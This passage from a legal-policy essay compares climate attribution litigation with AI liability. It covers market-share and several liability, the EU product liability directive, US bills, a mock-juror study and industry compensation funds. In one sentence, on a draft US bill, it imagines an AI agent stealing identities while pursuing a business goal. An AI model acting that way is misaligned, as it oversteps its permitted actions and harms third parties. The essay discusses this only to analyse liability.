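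Quilcaille and colleagues calculate both figures and average them. In the example, each company then accounts for 49.5 per cent of the risk, and the remaining 1 per cent is natural. With two companies, this average equals the Shapley value, a method from game theory that researchers have suggested for workers exposed to both asbestos and tobacco. With 180 producers, it only approximates that value, but the parts added up to the total for every heatwave except one, which Quilcaille's team dropped.

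Estimates for individual heatwaves are often very uncertain because the most extreme ones are so rare, according to Scientific American. The central estimate is that warming made the 2021 heatwave in the north-western United States more than 10,000 times as likely, but the lower end of the range is seven times. The estimate of how much hotter warming made it is less uncertain, at 3.1°C with a range of 1.4°C to 5.1°C.

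The disaster database also covers the world unevenly, with only nine of its 226 heatwaves in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean. The study leaves out aerosols, the tiny particles that burning fuel releases. Including their combined effect would reduce the fossil fuel industry's contribution by about 10 per cent. The study also covers only the heat itself, so a plaintiff would still have to connect the extra heat to a death or a failed crop.

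### From Kivalina to state law

Kivalina is a village of about 400 people on a barrier island in Alaska. Sea ice used to protect it from autumn storms, and as the ice retreated the shore began to wash away. In 2008 the village sued about two dozen oil, coal and power companies for the cost of moving, which government agencies had estimated at between $95 million and $400 million.

A federal judge dismissed the case in 2009, partly because the villagers could not trace the erosion to any particular company's emissions. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Native Village of Kivalina v. ExxonMobil* for a different reason: the Clean Air Act had displaced the federal common law the village relied on, so the question belonged to Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency.

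Better attribution science could have met the first judge's objection but not the second court's, so later plaintiffs turned mainly to state law. They differ widely in how much they ask each company to pay.

Multnomah County in Oregon has sued oil companies for $50 billion over the 2021 heatwave. A group of towns in Puerto Rico went further in their complaint over the 2017 hurricanes, calling the defendants "more than a substantial cause, jointly and severally" of the storms (quoted in Callahan and Mankin).

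The estimated heat losses attributed to Chevron correspond to about 2.4 per cent of historical emissions. If warming had caused all of a $50 billion loss, a company with that share would owe about $1.2 billion under several liability, but could owe the full $50 billion under joint and several liability. The matching argument for market-share liability, that each company pays for about the harm it caused, supports only the smaller figure.

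### Lliuya v. RWE

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below a lake fed by a melting glacier. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE for a share of the cost of protecting the house from a flood. He first asked for 0.47 per cent, his estimate of RWE's share of global industrial greenhouse gas emissions since the Industrial Revolution. By the end of the case the figure had fallen to 0.38 per cent, because other emitters had grown faster. The sum at stake was roughly €17,000.

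A court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016. The appeal court in Hamm let it go forward the next year, and judges and experts visited Huaraz in 2022. The claim relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets a property owner require whoever is interfering with the property to stop or, in some cases, to pay for removing the danger. The owner does not have to show that they were careless.

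On 28 May 2025 the Hamm court dismissed the appeal after rejecting nearly all of RWE's legal arguments. RWE had argued that its 0.38 per cent share of emissions was too small to matter. According to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*, the court answered that it had to compare RWE's contribution with those of other emitters, not with the world total. One study ranked RWE 42nd among the carbon majors, so its contribution was substantial by that measure.

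The court also held that RWE's emissions met the German version of the but-for test, because the risk of a flood would have been slightly lower without them. The court avoided the problem with the 3-metre wall by treating the added risk, rather than the flood, as what RWE caused. It also held that from the mid-1960s a company like RWE could have foreseen the danger, and that permits to run power stations did not oblige Lliuya to tolerate a threat to his house.

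Lliuya lost because his house was not in enough danger. The court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching it within 30 years at about 1 per cent. His own expert wanted to multiply that by two to four to allow for further warming, but the court said the risk would still be below 5 per cent, too low for a claim under section 1004.

Verfassungsblog's *Success Without Victory* (2025) criticises the experts for leaving out rockfalls, which can also send a wave out of a mountain lake, and for projecting past records into the future without adjustment. It also suggests that a neighbour living closer to the river might have won. Both points seem fair, though the one about the neighbour is a guess about evidence nobody has presented.

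The judgment's value as a precedent is limited. Lower German courts do not have to follow it, and Harnischmacher and Poeschke contrast it with the decisions of other German appeal courts. The court also accepted that attribution could support liability, but never had to decide whether Lliuya could prove that RWE's emissions had melted his glacier, because the claim failed on the flood risk.

Even RWE's share depended on which emissions were counted. *Haftung für globale Emissionen?*, a briefing by the German Bundestag's research service, gives it as 0.38 per cent of industrial carbon dioxide emissions or 0.24 per cent of all carbon dioxide emissions. Using the second figure would cut RWE's bill by more than a third for the same conduct.

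Four residents of the Indonesian island of Pari have brought a similar claim against the cement company Holcim in Switzerland, based on a share of 0.42 per cent. Claims for such small shares are easier to defend as fair than a demand for the whole loss, but expensive to pursue. Lliuya spent ten years on a case worth €17,000 and would have needed to win more than 260 like it to recover the full cost.

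### Suncor v. Boulder County

The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor in 2018. They say the companies misled the public about climate change and contributed to damage in Colorado. Their claims include nuisance, trespass and unjust enrichment. The Colorado Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2025, and the companies took it to the US Supreme Court.

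The Supreme Court heard arguments on 5 October 2026. It is considering whether federal law bars state claims over the effects of emissions from other states and countries, and whether it has the power to decide the case at this early stage. CU Boulder Today's *A landmark Boulder climate case is heading to SCOTUS. What's at stake?* (2026) reports that a decision is likely before summer 2027. *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that more than two dozen similar claims could depend on the decision.

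The companies' broadest argument is that the Constitution's structure allows only federal law to govern this subject. Drugmand (2026) reports in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* that several justices seemed doubtful. Justice Jackson said that the limit the companies wanted on claims over out-of-state conduct seemed "very close to a causation test", which a state court could apply once it had heard the facts. Justice Kavanaugh was more receptive to the companies and pointed to earlier decisions limiting what states can do about pollution from elsewhere.

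Justice Alito is not taking part, so the court could split four to four, which would leave the Colorado ruling in place. It could also decide that the case has come too early. Either way, Boulder could continue its suit but would still have to prove causation. According to Climate Solutions News' *Supreme Court to Open Term With Climate Liability Case* (2026), no American state or local government had brought a climate damages case to trial by September 2026.

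Boulder's lawyer told the justices that the case was about deception rather than emissions. That may help Boulder avoid the Clean Air Act, but it makes attribution harder. Removing all of ExxonMobil's emissions from a simulation shows how its fuel affected the climate. But if the wrong was deception, Boulder needs to show how much less fuel people would have burned had the company told the truth.

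Suppose ExxonMobil would have emitted a tenth less if it had been honest. Callahan and Mankin attribute $1.91 trillion of heat losses to the company, and the nearly linear relationship they find between emissions and losses suggests that about $190 billion of that came from the deception. The true figure could be much higher if the deception also delayed laws that would have cut everyone's emissions. Climate models cannot determine this figure because it depends on what voters, customers and legislators would have done.

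### Vermont and New York charge by share

State legislatures can avoid some of these problems by writing the division of liability into law. In May 2024, Vermont became the first state to pass a climate superfund act, named after the federal law that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Mankin had submitted a draft of his study with Callahan that February, while legislators were considering the bill. New York passed its own act in December 2024.

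The Vermont and New York laws both apply to fossil fuel companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of emissions over a set period, which in Vermont runs from 1995 to 2024. Each company owes a share of the state's climate change costs in proportion to its emissions. New York set the total at $75 billion over 25 years. The state does not have to prove that a company was careless or connect its emissions to a particular flood.

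In effect, this is several liability by share, with a minimum size that excludes small producers. It is a little like the Hamm court's comparison with other emitters, but it uses a fixed number instead of a judge's view of what is substantial.

Opponents soon challenged both laws. The US Chamber of Commerce and the American Petroleum Institute sued Vermont in December 2024, and 22 states led by West Virginia sued New York in February 2025. The federal government sued both states that May. The challengers argue, among other things, that only federal law can govern emissions that cross state lines, and that it is unfair to charge companies for conduct that was lawful at the time.

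The first of these arguments overlaps with the companies' case in *Suncor*, so a broad ruling for the companies would also endanger the superfund laws. In September 2026, Republicans in Congress introduced bills to shield fossil fuel companies from climate claims.

### Why most AI harm is unlike warming

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere and stays there for a very long time, so the air above Lliuya's glacier contains gas from RWE's power stations, Chevron's petrol and every other large source. No big emitter could therefore clear itself by proving that its gas went elsewhere.

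The pensioner's case is more like the DES cases. Attribution science cannot help to divide her loss, because one supplier's model wrote the script and the other three suppliers contributed nothing to the harm. The New Hampshire petrol case is closer to the climate cases, because the refiners' fuel had mixed in the tanks.

Many separate AI harms are also easy to mistake for one combined harm. If four models write scripts for 1,000 separate frauds, each victim's loss still traces to one script and one model. The frauds add up to a social problem, but each victim would have lost the same amount if the other 999 frauds had never happened.

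Emissions also have a common unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever releases it, and scientists can convert methane into a roughly equivalent amount. AI output can be counted in tokens, but the count does not measure harm. A million tokens of cookery advice add nothing to a developer's share of the harm when bad medical advice poisons patients. An oil company also knows how many barrels it sold, even if it does not know who burned them, whereas the publisher of an open model does not know how many copies exist or how much text they produce.

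In one respect, shares of a harm are easier to estimate for AI than for climate change. Nearly all the relevant AI use has happened within a few years, and hosted providers could still have the records, whereas climate researchers have to reconstruct companies' production from as far back as the 1850s.

### Working out the doctor's claim

This approach suits the false posts about the doctor better, because every post could reach the same patients. A court would need something to count, like the emissions data; a baseline, like the simulation without the company; and a model of the damage, like the relationship between heat and income.

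Views by people who might have used the practice are a better unit than posts, since many false posts attract no readers. The website that carried the posts should have a good record of views, but that record will not show which model wrote each post.

The court needs only each model's share of the posts, not the source of each one. Suppose two models wrote 10,000 posts, and a style detector correctly identifies each model's posts 80 per cent of the time. It labels 5,600 posts as A's and 4,400 as B's. If A had written 6,000, the detector would have labelled 4,800 of those correctly and added 800 of B's 4,000 by mistake, for a total of 5,600. So A wrote about 6,000, though the label on any single post is fairly weak evidence. The method fails if an unlisted model wrote some of the posts, or if the detector labels two models' writing almost identically, as some detectors did with Claude and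 certain Chinese models.

The baseline is what people would have read about the doctor without the AI posts. Human enemies might have written some false posts anyway, and perhaps more without AI to write them. Suppose the doctor lost $500,000 and the posts received 100,000 relevant views: 40,000 for model A's, 30,000 for B's, 10,000 for C's and 20,000 for posts that people wrote themselves.

Each model's contribution depends on how views of the posts lead to lost patients. The table compares three possibilities. In the first, every view costs the practice $5. In the second, each of the first 50,000 views costs $8 and each later one costs $2, because by then most patients who would leave have already left. In the third, the practice loses nothing until the posts reach 55,000 views, when it closes and loses the whole $500,000.

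| How the damage grows | Loss avoided without A | Without B | Without C | Sum of the three | Loss avoided without all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily | $200,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Quickly, then slowly | $80,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 | $160,000 | $340,000 |
| All at once | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $500,000 |

Removing one company at a time gives the right answer only in the first row, and heat losses in Callahan and Mankin's results behave roughly like that row. In the last row, each developer can prove that the practice would have closed even without its model, yet the three models together caused the whole loss.

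A court could divide the last row's $500,000 by views, in which case A would owe $250,000, B $187,500 and C $62,500. Under the Shapley value, A would owe about $333,000, and B and C about $83,000 each, although B's posts had three times as many views as C's. This is because A's posts and the human ones would have been enough to close the practice, while B's or C's would have been enough only with another model's posts as well. Dividing by views is easier to explain to a jury and seems fairer to C. But no measurement can settle which method to use, because both are consistent with the same facts.

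Nobody seems to have estimated a curve of this kind for false posts. Researchers could compare many doctors who faced different numbers of them, but genuine scandals also attract angry posts and drive patients away, so the researchers might mistake losses caused by scandals for losses caused by false posts. An average curve might also fit this doctor badly. A surgeon in a large city and the only doctor in a small town could lose very different numbers of patients after the same 100,000 views.

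Unlike Lliuya, the doctor would also have to separate the careless part of each developer's conduct from the rest. If reasonable safeguards would have stopped half of A's posts, A's carelessness would account for 20,000 of the 40,000 views, and A would owe $100,000 instead of $200,000 in the first row of the table.

Thousands of people may have adapted the models that wrote the posts. A court could compare their contributions, as the Hamm court did, and ignore those whose versions were responsible for only a handful of views. But the 166 smaller carbon majors have emitted almost as much as the 14 largest, and if the same were true of adapted models, ignoring the small contributors would leave the doctor without a large part of the damages.

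Fraud can also produce a combined harm, if the claim is for the cost of protection. Suppose criminals use dozens of models to imitate customers' voices on the phone, and a bank spends $10 million on new identity checks. No single call made the checks necessary. The bank is in much the same position as Lliuya, who wanted help paying for defences against a danger that many companies had created.

The bank would probably have better evidence than the doctor, because it can record the calls and count how many used a synthetic voice. Suppose 80 per cent did, and one developer's model produced 5 per cent of all the calls. If the cost of protection rises in proportion to the number of calls, that developer's share is $500,000. But the bank might have needed the same checks to stop the 20 per cent of calls that humans made, in which case the AI calls cost it nothing extra. Even if the bank could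 show that the AI calls did add to its costs, many courts would dismiss its negligence claim before considering the call evidence, because it has lost only money.

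## Statutes that ease proof, require records or pool payment

Judges developed, case by case, the rules that would probably defeat the bank and might defeat the doctor. A legislature can change them all at once. It can make causation easier to prove, require companies to keep records that identify a model, or charge a whole industry so that victims don't have to identify anyone.

### The European Union's presumptions of cause

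The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes proof much easier for injured people. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product and treats the developer as its manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused the damage, but need not prove carelessness.

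Several rules make that proof easier. If the claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect was a likely cause, without explaining how the AI works internally. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

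In Germany, where judges demand practical certainty, proof of a "likely" cause could be a much lower standard. But the directive does not define "likely", so it is unclear whether a 40 per cent chance would be enough.

The presumptions still produce all-or-nothing results for indeterminate plaintiffs, because the directive has no rule that reduces damages to the probability of causation. Suppose the health chatbot's 130 patients prove that it was defective and that taking the wrong medicine is typical of the defect. The court must then presume causation for every patient, although the chatbot caused only 30 of the admissions. The developer could reply that each admission had a 77 per cent chance of happening anyway. If the court accepts this as a rebuttal, none of the patients recovers. If it does not, and each patient lost $10,000, the developer owes $1.3 million for $300,000 of harm.

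The presumptions also link a defect to an injury without establishing whose product was defective. Under the directive, companies are jointly and severally liable only if each is already liable for the same damage. A claimant would need a national rule, such as the Dutch one, to hold four developers liable because one of them must be responsible.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Under the proposal, a claimant who proved the defendant's fault could have asked the court to presume that the fault had influenced the AI system's output. She would still have had to prove that the output caused her damage, so she would first have had to identify the model that produced it.

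### Suppliers that cannot name the maker

The Product Liability Directive helps when someone in the supply chain has the missing information. If nobody can identify a manufacturer, importer or other responsible company in the EU, the injured person can ask the distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to answer within a month becomes liable itself. Under this rule, a pharmacy that could not say whose DES it had sold would have been liable.

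This gives shops and importers a reason to keep records. The maker of an app has an even stronger reason, because it counts as the manufacturer of the whole product and is liable for defective components within its control. In the earlier example, an app sent patients' questions to several companies' models and kept no record of which one answered. Those patients might need market-share liability to reach the models' developers under American law. The directive lets them sue the app's maker for all their damages, and the maker then has to work out which developer owes it a contribution.

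The pensioner has no supplier to ask, because she never bought or used the product. The directive probably doesn't cover her loss anyway, since it applies to death, injury, damaged property and some lost data but excludes purely economic loss.

A hospital patient hurt in an AI-assisted cyberattack has a better claim, though perhaps not against the developer of the attacker's model. It would be hard to call a model defective because a criminal misused it, since safety under the directive depends mainly on ordinary and predictable use. But the hospital's own software may have been defective if it contained the weakness the attacker exploited, and the directive does not reduce the software maker's liability because a third party also contributed to the harm. The patient could recover in full from a known software company without finding out which AI model the attacker used.

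### Open models under the directive

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, even if it is uploaded to a public repository. A company that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, but the original developer is not.

A university that publishes a model for research would probably qualify. A large company's position is less certain, because the directive says free supply can still be commercial, and a company may release weights to attract customers for its other services. The exemption also describes software with openly shared source code that anyone may use, change and pass on. Some developers publish weights without the training code or forbid certain uses in the licence, and a court might decide their models are not open source in this sense.

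Anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market commercially becomes its manufacturer. The original manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose later. It can't do so if the modification was within its control, which includes modifications it authorised. An open licence authorises everyone to modify the model, so a literal reading of the directive could make a commercial publisher of open weights liable for a dangerous change made by a stranger. A court might well read it more narrowly, since the publisher has no practical control over what strangers do.

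### Laws that require records

Better records would prevent many identification problems. Under the directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it lacks logging that the law requires. But the EU's AI Act requires automatic logging only in high-risk systems, and those duties do not yet apply. The directive's disclosure rules cover only the parties to a case and leave requests to third parties to national law. A victim who does not know which provider to sue therefore cannot use these rules to search every provider's logs.

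Laws that require AI-generated content to be marked address the problem of the indeterminate defendant more directly. The AI Act requires providers to mark such content as artificial, but the mark need not name the model's maker. A California law requires large providers to embed their names in AI-generated images, video and audio. This might help the bank trace a cloned voice, if the label can still be detected after the audio passes through a phone line, but it would not help the pensioner, because the law does not cover text.

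### The American bills

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. The bill would let individuals, classes and attorneys general sue developers in federal court over defective designs, missing warnings and unreasonably dangerous products. AIP's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* lists no action on the bill since its introduction.

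In their summary of the bill, Durbin and Hawley mention no presumption of cause and no rule for dividing liability among possible sources. They do say that a deployer can stand in for the developer as defendant if the developer is insolvent, is outside the court's jurisdiction or "cannot otherwise be made to answer for the harm". A court could perhaps apply that phrase to a developer nobody can identify, which would let the patients sue the maker of the app that uses several models. But the bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates the system, even for personal purposes, so the deployer in the pensioner's case is the fraudster.

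The bill would also bar foreign developers from making a system available in the United States until they appoint an American agent to receive lawsuits. That would make it easier to sue a company such as Moonshot over its own service, but it would help much less when the harm comes from a copy of an open model that a stranger has re-uploaded.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and in early December 2026 it had one Republican backer. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would help the victims of an agent that steals identities while trying to build a business, because they would not need to show which precaution the developer failed to take. They would still have to know whose agent it was. The draft seems less useful to the pensioner, since the fraudster intended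 the model to write the script.

Two other proposals appeared in October 2026. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.

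### How jurors divide the blame

A Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 holds developers and deployers liable according to their relative fault in certain discrimination cases where an automated system materially influenced an important decision. The AI LEAD Act would instead allow joint and several liability if both companies contributed to the harm. Under either approach, someone must assign percentages of fault, and a jury may want to assign some to the AI itself, which cannot pay damages.

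Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people reassign the blame they first place on an AI system. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and asked each to judge two of four accidents involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a dangerous weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and divided the blame again among the other three.

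Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks for both cases, 69 (36 per cent) blamed the AI in at least one, giving 97 such judgments in total. In 71 of these (73 per cent), at least part of the AI's share later moved to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Some of that movement was arithmetic, since removing one party raises the others' percentages. After allowing for this, the researchers found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 judgments (27 per cent).

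One participant first assigned 10 per cent of the blame for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. In the second round, the participant assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the deployer and 45 to the user. Suppose the loss was $100,000 and the user has no money. Under several liability, the deployer would owe $30,000 on the second-round figures, compared with $55,000 if it had taken on the AI's whole share. Under joint and several liability, it could owe $75,000, because it could have to cover the user's share as well. That rule therefore protects the victim when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victim.

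The third round tested whether jurors would adjust their findings to help the victim. Some participants learned about a rule that produces a sudden jump in payment, such as joint and several liability, and a calculator converted their percentages into dollars. Only 10 of their 258 judgments crossed the threshold at which payment jumped, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that had not learned about such a rule. Across all the rules, knowing about the jump made a finding that favoured the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

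Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without tempting juries to invent fault. They note that Nevada and Oregon already make a similar exception for hazardous substances. The evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. The estimated effect of making a defendant liable for everything once it bears 51 per cent of the blame was 6.8 points, but it could have been as high as 14.9. The participants also worked alone, whereas a determined juror might persuade the other eleven.

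The study treats the developer and the deployer as one party, and every scenario makes clear whose system was involved. It is therefore useful for understanding cases like *Raine*, but of little use for cases involving text that can't be traced to a particular system.

### A model market-share statute

Several courts that refused market-share liability said the decision belonged to the legislature. Page (2019) responded in *Write This Down* by drafting a statute for states to adopt, which both state and federal judges would have to apply.

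Page's statute largely follows New York's rule. It bases liability on national market shares, makes each defendant liable only for its own share, and does not let a defendant escape liability by proving that it did not cause the plaintiff's injury. The plaintiff must have searched diligently for the maker and failed to find it. She cannot recover punitive damages, and she must sue within three years of when she discovered, or should have discovered, the injury.

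The plaintiff has to name only one manufacturer as a defendant. Page expects that manufacturer to bring its competitors into the case to reduce its own share. This seems mistaken, because under several liability a manufacturer with 40 per cent of the market owes $40,000 of a $100,000 loss whether or not anyone else is in court. It benefits from proving how much its competitors sold, but not from making them defendants. The plaintiff would have to sue the others to recover the rest.

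The statute would not apply to the pensioner's four suppliers. It covers only physically or chemically identical products that come from several manufacturers, and independently trained models have different weights. Exact copies of one open model are identical, but they all come from one developer. Page raises a similar question, which the statute does not resolve, about whether the printers' owners or the company that sold the design should pay when many people 3D-print the same faulty design.

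A legislature could adapt the draft by replacing the requirement of identical units with Rostron's risk-weighted shares. It should also let companies clear themselves. Page rejects this because it favours companies rich enough to investigate and would require courts to recalculate the shares for every plaintiff. Both objections are reasonable for pills sold decades ago, but much weaker for a hosted provider that can search its logs cheaply. Page accepts that digital records will make it harder for plaintiffs to show that they cannot identify the maker, which would be a good outcome.

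### Suing to stop the development of AI

Page's statute still requires a particular injured person. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's unfair-competition law instead of an identified injury from a model. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that the suit cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

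The nonprofits do not have to show which company's model harmed which person, because they want to stop conduct that they say all five companies share. They must still show some causation, since private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property as a result of the unfair practice. In 2023, however, the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by spending staff time responding to a threat to its mission. The law does not offer damages, so the pensioner would not get her savings back even if the nonprofits won everything they asked for.

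### Three funds that an industry pays for

The EU directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for people who cannot recover from any company, preferably without public money. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* draws on environmental and vaccine law for ways to decide who owes what when many companies build one system. The American schemes for hazardous waste, vaccines and nuclear accidents are useful models because each relaxes a different part of what claimants must prove.

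| Scheme | Who pays | On what measure | Proof of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superfund (1980) | Oil and chemical companies through taxes; polluters through lawsuits | Barrels of oil and tonnes of chemicals; the cost of cleaning each site | A polluter's link to the site, but not that its own waste made the clean-up necessary |
| Vaccine injury programme (1986) | Vaccine makers, through a tax that raises the price | 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents | None for a listed injury that appears within a set time; otherwise, that a vaccine probably caused it |
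| Price-Anderson Act (1957) | Operators of nuclear reactors | Insurance for their own sites, then up to about $158 million per reactor after a major accident | That the accident caused the injury |

Superfund deals best with combined harm. When waste from many companies has mixed at one site, the government can usually recover the whole cost from any of them, unless that company shows a reasonable way to divide it. The taxes help pay for sites where nobody responsible can be found or can afford to pay. But Superfund pays to clean up land, so people who become ill near a site still have to sue under ordinary tort law, with its problems of proof.

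The vaccine programme removes the indeterminate defendant problem because the claim is against the government, whatever the brand. A family like Deanna Marrero's, whose doctor kept no record of the maker, could claim without that record. The programme also eases the indeterminate plaintiff problem through its table of injuries. A child who develops a listed condition soon enough after a vaccination receives compensation unless the government proves another cause. Some payments will therefore go to children who would have become ill anyway.

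American nuclear operators pay for one another's accidents. If a disaster exhausts the $500 million of insurance on one site, every operator in the country contributes to a second layer of cover, and the two layers together total roughly $16 billion. This ensures there is money but does little for people who cannot prove causation. About 2,000 people sued over illnesses they blamed on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The federal courts rejected the test cases, largely because the plaintiffs could not show that they had received a high enough dose of radiation.

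### A levy on AI developers

A fund could compensate the pensioner without identifying the model behind her script. Its administrators would need to decide whether she was a victim of a scripted fraud, which is fairly easy, and how much of the cost of such frauds AI developers should bear. If 1,000 people lose $10,000 each and models wrote half of the scripts, developers should pay $5 million of the $10 million loss. Taxes, banks or some other source would have to cover the other $5 million, or each victim would receive only half of what they lost.

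Developers' shares of the $5 million would depend on the measure used to set the levy, as with market-share liability. In the earlier market of three suppliers, a levy on revenue would take about $3.57 million from the expensive hosted service, $1.43 million from the cheap one and nothing from the developer of the open model. A levy on tokens would take $500,000 from the expensive service, $2 million from the cheap one and $2.5 million from the open model's developer, which earned nothing from the model.

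There are a few ways to make open models contribute:

- The publisher could pay once, on release, according to the computing power it used in training. This is easier to measure than later use, and a threshold could exempt small university teams. But training costs are a poor guide to harm, since a cheap model can write a good fraud script, and a foreign publisher might not pay.
- Companies that run open models for customers could pay by the token. They have the records, but this would miss private copies, which are the ones a careful fraudster would use.
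- Buyers of AI chips could pay, much as a tax on crude oil applies whoever burns the fuel. This would reach new chips that run private copies. It would also charge people who use the same chips to forecast the weather, and miss the chips people already own.

The second option seems the most practical, perhaps with the first for the largest models. Hosted services would then pay for some of the harm caused by private copies. That is unfair to them, but a small levy spread across millions of customers is much less unfair than a judgment against one developer that was probably not responsible.

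A flat levy also has the weakness of charging careful and careless developers the same amount. Insurers deal with this by charging more to customers with worse records, and a fund could do the same where it had good evidence of risk. It could also pay victims first and then sue any developer whose logs or watermark identified its model, as the government does with polluters under Superfund. A fund handling 1,000 frauds could afford searches that the pensioner could not, and might notice that the same model had written hundreds of the scripts.

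To compensate injuries like those of the health chatbot's patients, a fund would need something like the vaccine table, but there seems to be too little research on chatbots to write one. The fund could pay each of the 130 patients about $2,300 instead of paying them all in full, but only if it had a reliable estimate of how much admissions had risen. The nuclear arrangement is more promising for a rare catastrophe, because developers would pay little unless the disaster happened and would have a reason to monitor one another's safety. It would work only for companies that a government can license and force to pay, which excludes many publishers of open weights.

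The pensioner might be compensated without a levy on AI. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims of scam bank transfers up to £85,000, whether a model or a human wrote the script. The sender's and recipient's firms each pay half. The rule gives payment firms a strong reason to stop suspicious transfers, but it doesn't give AI developers any reason to test whether their models can be used for fraud.
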